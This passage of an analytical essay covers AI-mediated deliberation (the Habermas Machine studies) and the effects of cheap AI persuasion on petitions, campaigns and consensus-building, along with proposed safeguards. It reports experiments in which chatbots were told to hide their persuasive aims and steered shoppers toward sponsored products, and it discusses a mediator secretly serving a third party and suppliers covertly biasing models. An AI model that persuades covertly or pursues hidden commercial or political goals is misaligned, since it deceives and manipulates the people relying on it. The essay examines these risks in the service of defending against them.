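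4. Participants criticise their top-ranked statement in private, and the system uses the criticisms to write new statements for them to rank.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs in a comparison that left out the round of criticism. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

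The discussions also changed people's views on the underlying questions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person in 25 switching to the larger side. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

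Majorities gained more often than minorities, but the system also gave weight to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, by a measure based on the position expressed in the text.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

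An AI mediator could be most valuable where agreement now takes years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys. Patients and doctors both praised the result, but it took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could discuss a local question at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, group the tables into clusters of ten, and then look for agreement among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. A system that simply maximised approval in such a large group might produce a bland statement that nobody minds.

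People's limited attention constrains these systems too. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but an agreement between representatives is weaker evidence of what people would accept after thinking about the question themselves.

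The experiments also do not show how AI mediation would work among people with something to gain. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) found in simulations that mediators using language models helped coalitions agree faster, but it left the problem of participants misreporting their preferences to later research. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that participants can skew a consensus-writing AI through the text they submit, and that defences substantially reduce the problem.

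### Trusting a mediated agreement

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is reassuring, but such reports may miss effective persuasion, because people rarely experience it as pressure.

A better test is whether the mediator wants anything besides agreement. Suppose that five neighbours would each pay up to £60 for a shared fence, and a builder would accept £40 from each. A mediator who secretly worked for the builder could propose £58. All five would agree and be slightly better off, but the builder would get nearly all the gain. Nobody would have lied to the neighbours or changed how much they valued the fence. Letting them rank several proposals would help only if the list included a cheaper one.

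Agreement on a statement can also hide disagreement about what it means. A residents' group might unanimously endorse "fair access to parking" while half its members expect permits and half expect free spaces. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully sharing the view it expresses. Such an endorsement may be enough for setting an agenda. Before treating the statement as a decision, the group could ask each member how it applies to two or three real cases and see whether the answers match.

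*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, which Habermas himself did not think should be organised around reaching agreement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, so they avoid the social pressure of a meeting but lose the chance to build the trust they may need when they carry out the decision.

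These objections are strongest where people have to keep working together. They matter less for a one-off consultation, where the practical alternative is often an opinion poll or no consultation. In either case, a mediated agreement would deserve more trust if it lasted. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows whether these shifts fade as quickly as those in the debating experiments.

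### Repairs

A group can require a second vote, after a delay, before a decision becomes final. Suppose a proposal needs 67 votes in an assembly of 100. Fifty members support it, and skilled conversations win over another 20, so it passes the first vote with 70. If only about a seventh of the converts still support it some months later, it gets 53 votes and fails. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, which also gives voters a chance to intervene. However, delay holds up good proposals too, and it gives holdouts more time to bargain. As with petitions, a persuader could also talk to everyone again just before the second vote.

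A proposal's chance of passing depends heavily on the rules for repeated votes. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing any one vote, and the votes are independent, it has a 4 percent chance of passing two in a row. But if its supporters need to win only one vote out of five, their chance is 67 percent. Groups that let anyone reopen a question, as Wikipedia does, give supporters these repeated chances. They could require new evidence before reopening a recent decision, or make supporters wait longer after each failure.

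Written reasons also help because other people can check them. Resnick says that a chair who overrules an objection owes the objector a reasoned explanation. But AI can write excellent reasons for almost anything, so written reasons no longer show that somebody has thought hard about the question. The requirement to give reasons works better with a length limit, since AI lost its lead over debaters when its replies had to be short and slow. A group could allow each participant 200 words per issue and keep a public list that includes each objection once, with one agreed answer. A participant who repeated an objection would get a link to the answer instead of another debate. The chair would need the power to waive the limit, since it would sometimes cut off a real expert with a complicated point.

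Rotating the chair makes it harder to cultivate the person who decides. If an organisation draws the chair of each dispute at random from a pool of 20 experienced people shortly before the decision, a persuader has to befriend all 20 or risk having befriended the wrong ones. But frequent rotation loses expertise, and new chairs may be easier to sway because they know less about the subject.

For a project like XZ, rotation could make matters worse, since the attacker got in by offering to take over some of the work. Maintainers would be safer if a second person had to approve every release, preferably someone the first did not recruit. They would also be less vulnerable if companies that depend on their software paid for some help, because a maintainer with enough time has less reason to accept a stranger's offer.

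## When every side can persuade cheaply

If persuasion takes little money or effort, opponents can use it too, and the two efforts might cancel out. They could even leave the public better informed, since each side has a reason to mention what the other left out. Economic theory supports this hope under certain conditions, but petitions, donations and recruitment often don't meet them.

### What an opponent adds

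Suppose a company wants to build a dam. Residents think there is a 30 percent chance that the dam would benefit the area, and they will support it if they think the chance is at least 50 percent. The company has to publish whatever its study finds, but it can choose how demanding the study is. It picks one that always produces a favourable report if the dam is good, and does so three times in seven if the dam is bad. The chance of a favourable report is then 60 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and after a favourable report there is a 50 percent chance that the dam is good. Residents who understand all this still support the dam after a favourable report, so the company has a 60 percent chance of winning their support even though the dam has only a 30 percent chance of being good.

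An opponent can spoil this strategy by paying for a thorough study whenever the company's report is favourable. The second study stops the dam half the time, so the opponent gains from it. The residents learn the truth, and the company wins only when the dam is good.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that competition between persuaders doesn't always increase the information people get. But if, roughly, each persuader acting alone can add any available information to what the others reveal, the outcome is never less informative than if they had colluded, whatever each of them wants.

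Suppose instead that two laboratories each hold half of the data about the dam, and neither half is informative without the other. If one laboratory stays silent, the other achieves nothing by publishing. Both may therefore stay silent, even if both would like residents to know the answer. If they had worked together, they would have published everything.

The theory is most encouraging when persuaders have directly opposed interests. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that such persuaders typically reveal everything, however many there are. But these models usually assume that evidence is genuine. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), for example, persuaders choose what to investigate but can't lie about the results. An AI can make false claims, and people in the British debating experiments hardly noticed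 when it did.

### Tests of competing messages

Competition between persuaders helped in the laboratory, though less than the theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) compared one persuader with two. Two persuaders revealed more in total, though not everything, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more by using information from both.

Political arguments are harder to study because political questions rarely have a correct answer. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, showed people different combinations of arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth. One strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and one against was that it would hurt the economy. When people saw both, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, and the weak argument sometimes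 made the opposing strong one look better.

Arguments from two opposing sides don't necessarily cancel out. AI could help a side that has a good case but no skilled advocate, while a side without a good case might remain weak. Timing also matters. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) found that when people heard competing arguments weeks apart, the later one often had more influence. A petition campaign can ask for a signature right after making its case, before any opponent has replied.

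In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two copies of a language model defended different answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but they saw quotations that a computer had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

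This is good evidence that skilled opponents can help an audience find the truth, but the questions had right answers, the judges heard both sides, and nobody could invent a quotation. These conditions are more like those of a trial than those of a conversation outside a supermarket.

### When the other side is missing

Two sides with the same AI may still reach different numbers of people. If both pay $3.68 per conversation, the price in the unpaid advertising trial described earlier, a campaign with $1 million can afford about 272,000 conversations and one with $100,000 about 27,000. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. So the richer campaign would keep most of its advantage even if both sides were equally persuasive.

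An opponent may also not know whom to answer. In the first section's example, better persuasion let a fringe cause collect 100,000 signatures by approaching 250,000 people at $2 each, for $500,000. If the state has 3 million voters and the opponent doesn't know which of them the campaign will approach, reaching them all in advance at $2 each would cost $6 million. Broadcasting a reply would be cheaper, but it couldn't answer the specific claims the AI made in each private conversation.

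Some proposals have no organised opponents. Suppose a law would take $2 a year from each of those 3 million voters and give the money to one industry. The industry would gain $6 million a year, but no voter would lose enough to justify spending an evening fighting the law. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Cheap persuasion would help anyone who decided to organise the voters, since they could make their case to everyone who would listen. But someone would still have to notice the law, care enough to start organising, and pay to get people's attention.

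Competing persuasion is therefore most likely to cancel out in a well-publicised ballot measure with rich backers on both sides. Nobody may argue against a small charity appeal, an obscure petition or a private invitation to join a group, so cancelling out is least likely there.

### How audiences discount persuasion

People might protect themselves by trusting persuaders less. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk to them. The campaign would use either a person or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade.

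| Change on a seven-point scale | AI instead of a person, US | AI instead of a person, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
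| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |

*Too small to distinguish from zero.

People objected to AI mainly because they thought it was an improper way to campaign, and to persuasion mainly because they saw it as a threat to their freedom. But they were about as willing to talk to an AI as to a person. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI. People were asked about an imagined conversation, so their answers may not reliably predict whether they would reply to a real text message.

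Disapproval also doesn't protect people from being persuaded. In a later experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies that earlier research had found relatively easy to persuade people about. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label added little information, since at least 98 percent of each group realised they were talking to an AI.

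A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. These people argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't end it early, though in a real campaign some people might never have started it. The experiment can't show whether they became more careful because they knew the chatbot's aim or because they knew it had been told to hide it.

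Simpler warnings may work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to an AI. In one study, some also learned the particular AI's goal. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection. Both kinds of disclosure would probably help less in a petition drive, where anyone can see what the person with the clipboard wants.

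Even a strong discount would restore only some of the screening. In the first section's example, near-best persuasion raised the response rate from 40 to 60 percent for the popular cause and from 4 to 40 percent for the fringe one. If a disclosure halved both gains, the rates would be 50 and 22 percent. At $2 a contact, each supporter would cost the popular cause $4 and the fringe cause about $9, a little over twice as much. Before persuasion improved, the fringe cause paid ten times as much per supporter as the popular one.

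Discounting can hurt honest campaigns as well, because a campaign that uses chatbots responsibly can't easily prove it.

### When employers stopped trusting cover letters

Freelance job applications are a measured example of a signal that lost value when it stopped taking much effort to produce. Before language models, tailoring an application to a particular job took time, so doing it well was evidence that the applicant was able and interested. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job description, then estimated how much more employers would pay for a worker whose application was better tailored.

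Before language models became available, employers would pay considerably more for workers who sent polished applications. Afterwards they would not, because a polished application was no longer evidence of effort. Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often than before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

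The change in what employers would pay comes from observed choices, but the hiring figures come from a simulation, so they don't measure how many good workers lost jobs. Employers can also look at ratings, past work and bid prices, and they might learn to rely on these more as applications become less useful.

The quality of an applicant's letter used to be evidence about the applicant. Now that AI can write the letter, its quality no longer shows who made an effort, and an employer can ignore it. Easy persuasion is a different problem because it changes what people agree to. Even if a petition campaign persuaded a voter with little effort, the voter's signature is genuine, and an election official can't ignore it.

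The example suggests that people adapt when a signal becomes too easy to produce, and that adapting can leave them worse informed. Officials who no longer trust signatures might dismiss a popular petition along with a fringe one.

### Influence for the suppliers

If every campaign uses one of a few AI models, the companies that supply those models gain influence even when all campaigns have equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

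Suppose voters talk to two chatbots, one arguing for a ballot measure and one against it. The chatbot in favour moves opinion by 13 points. The one against uses the same AI, but its supplier has instructed it to add more caveats, and it moves opinion by 10 points the other way. If the second effect subtracts from the first, support rises by 3 points. Although neither campaign has better technology or more money, the supplier's instructions could change the result of a close vote held that day. If the vote were some months later and only a seventh of the effect lasted, the advantage would be about 0.4 points.

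An outright refusal is easy to notice, and the campaign can switch to another company or use an openly available model. A model that argues slightly worse for one side is harder to detect. A regulator could have the model argue both sides of an issue to random groups and compare the effects. If answers varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 27 points, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,300 people in each group by the rule of thumb given earlier. The regulator would also have to determine whether the difference came from bias in the model or from one side's policy being harder to defend.

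A supplier could instead try to influence its users directly. But in an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, giving a chatbot secret instructions about basic income had little effect on people using it for other things. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

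That limit seems weaker when people ask for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro randomly marked one in five products as sponsored and had people choose among them. People using a search page that gave sponsored products better positions chose a sponsored product 22.4 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. When a chatbot was told to promote these products and hide its intent, the figure was 40.7 percent. Five leading models produced similar results.

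A shopper has already raised the subject and usually cares less about the choice than a voter does about a political belief. Someone who asks a chatbot "Should I sign this petition?" has also raised the subject, and may know as little about it as about the products. A supplier might therefore influence obscure petitions more than presidential elections.

### What could replace the lost cost

Replacements for the lost cost protect different things, and each makes life harder for some legitimate causes.

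#### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood system gives each real person one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. A website can then accept one comment or vote from each person, so an operator can't invent a thousand supporters, but can still try to persuade real people.

Requiring a credential would do the most harm to causes whose supporters lack documents or have reason to fear being identified. A group for undocumented workers might lose the voices of many genuine members. Some would not trust the credential to hide their names, even if it did.

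#### Random selection

An institution can ask a random sample of people what they want instead of counting those who come forward. Suppose a state puts a question on the ballot if at least 20 percent of a sample want a vote on it. A cause with 4 percent support would get about 4 percent of the sample, even if it mobilised every supporter. Random selection removes the advantage of finding and organising existing supporters.

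Persuasion can still change the result, but it has to reach far more people. The cause would need 480,000 converts to raise its support from 4 to 20 percent in a state with 3 million voters. If a conversation wins over 37.5 percent of people who would otherwise refuse, that takes 1.28 million conversations, or about $2.6 million at $2 each. By comparison, it could get its 100,000 signatures for $500,000. The state would have to keep the sample secret until people answered. Otherwise, the persuader could concentrate on the few people whose views counted.

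The main losers would be small groups with strong needs. A proposal that matters greatly to the 3 percent of people who have a disability may never interest a fifth of a random sample. A petition lets those people show how much they care by working for it.

#### Caps on contact

Limiting how many people a campaign may approach, or how many appeals a person may receive, rations attention directly. It could also spare people the flood of requests that cheap persuasion might bring.

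A cap is hard to set. In the example with response rates of 60 and 40 percent, the popular cause has to approach about 167,000 people to get 100,000 signatures, and the fringe cause has to approach 250,000. Only a cap between those numbers would let the popular cause qualify and stop the fringe one. Before persuasion improved, any cap between 250,000 and 2.5 million would have worked. Officials would now have to know the response rates quite precisely. A campaign could also avoid the cap by splitting into several organisations.

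Limits on appeals would hurt famous organisations least, because people already know them and may seek them out. A new group would lose its best way of becoming known. If the state capped the total number of appeals each person could receive, it would also have to decide who could send them. Selling the places would favour the rich, while a lottery would give a new charity the same chance as an established one.

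#### Delay

Confirmation letters, second votes and other delays could restore some of the screening. Suppose a seventh of the gain in response rates lasts, as a seventh of the change in opinions did in the British experiments. The popular cause would keep about 43 percent of the people it approached, and the fringe cause about 9 percent. At $2 a contact, a lasting supporter would cost the popular cause about $4.70 and the fringe cause about $22. The fringe cause would pay nearly five times as much, so a delay could restore about half of the original ten-to-one difference.

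This makes delay the most promising replacement safeguard against persuasion itself, though the estimate assumes that willingness to act fades as quickly as opinion and that the persuader doesn't return. Delay would most hurt urgent causes, such as tenants trying to stop an eviction next week, and groups without the staff to keep in touch with supporters.

#### Personal AI advisers

People could use their own AI to filter appeals, check claims and give the opposing case that a private conversation would otherwise lack. This would cost campaigns nothing. It comes closer than the other replacements to the condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica identified, because the AI could add information whenever a persuader left something out.

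But people would then depend on whoever controls the adviser. The shopping experiment suggests how much a company could gain from hidden instructions. A cautious adviser might also block small, unfamiliar causes while letting well-known charities through, and people who could pay for a better adviser would get better protection.

Persuaders might respond to easier checking by being vague. An adviser can test a campaign's promise to cut rents by 10 percent more easily than a promise to "help renters". *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) presents a model in which easier fact-checking leads a persuader to reveal less, but the argument has a flaw. Under the payoff formula in the basic version, the persuader does best when everyone knows the truth, however easy checking is, and so should reveal everything from the start. The worry about vagueness is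 still reasonable, but this model doesn't establish it.

A user could get some protection by asking two advisers from competing companies and looking into any disagreement. That helps only if the companies don't share a bias, and it takes some of the time the adviser was supposed to save.
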